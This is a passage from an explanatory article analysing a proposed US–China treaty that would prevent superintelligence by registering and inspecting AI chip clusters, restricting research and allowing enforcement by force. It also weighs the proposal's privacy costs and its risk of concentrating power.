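That is six times the level at which the agreement would require approval, but about one-seventieth of the estimate for V4.1-Flash and less than 1% of the AI Act's threshold. Distributed training on this scale is therefore a problem for the approval rule, but not yet for the ban.

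Memory would also constrain a distributed run. If each site must hold a full copy of the model in training, 16 H100s limit the model to about 80 billion weights, as before. A developer could split the model between sites, but the sites would then have to communicate much more. Scher and colleagues included memory in their definition of a cluster partly to make illegal distributed training harder.

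### Why the agreement also restricts research

Better training methods would gradually make the limits too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. To provide the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor individual gaming computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible.

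The proposed treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and faster AI chips and ways of making them. Governments could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main conferences and millions know the basics. They concede that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could go unnoticed. So even the fullest plan for governing AI through chips also requires governments to monitor people.

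### Finding hidden clusters

A register is useful only if governments can find clusters that owners don't report. The draft's appendix gives a timetable for registering clusters of different sizes, starting when the agreement takes effect. The training times below use the appendix's assumptions of 8-bit precision and 50% utilization.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When governments should register it | Some of the best ways to find it |
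|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images and sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images and sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records and interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reports and undercover purchases |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reports and undercover purchases |

Under the timetable, all but the largest clusters would come under monitoring before, or at about the time, they could finish a banned run. The largest could finish one within hours, so governments would need to be monitoring them before the agreement began. The main text gives every country 120 days to find and register all its clusters, but in the appendix, work on the smallest isn't expected to finish until the second year.

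Small clusters are hard to find because they use little power. A hundred H100s draw about 70 kilowatts and 16 draw about 11, far too little for a satellite to recognise. Smuggled chips may not appear in the buyer's sales records either. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than the roughly 67,000 chips implied by US prosecutors' allegations, and would be enough for more than 60 networks of 1,600 chips each, like the one in the previous example.

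A country that suspects a hidden site could request a surprise inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Both would rely heavily on their own spies, satellites and informants. The draft treaty promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

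### Privacy, enforcement and power

Inspectors would see valuable code and sometimes personal data, such as medical records used for training. To protect this material, the draft includes supervised access, logs of what inspectors look at, and a ban on removing data from the site. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this unfair, and these are also places where a government could most easily hide a training run.

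Monitoring inference also raises a privacy problem. Ansari compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance, and notes that it is unresolved whether existing privacy law allows it in the detail that enforcement needs. An agreement to monitor only training would mostly avoid this problem. It would remain if inspectors reran a company's declared inference, because they would need its customers' requests.

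Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, a member country with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb their chips. The other members would agree not to retaliate, but that promise wouldn't bind countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and that the Council would review each attack. But the Council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

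A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They prefer to keep the chips rather than destroy them now, because existing AI is useful and they trust monitoring to give enough warning. Someone who took their fears seriously might want to destroy the chips, so that a country breaking its promise would need years to replace them.

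Another objection is that the plan would give governments dangerous powers over computing and research. The United States and China could also amend the agreement without other members' consent. Scher and colleagues admit that the controls could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply holds only if superintelligence is close and the agreement can prevent it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the 2025 book behind the proposal, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a much fuller case that superintelligence would be catastrophic than that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments need one now.

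Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could build up to the full agreement in stages. They would first share limited information about their chips and research, then exchange confidential lists of data centres each year and warn each other of large training runs. They would not test methods for verifying what the chips were doing until the third stage, when they would also negotiate the limits.
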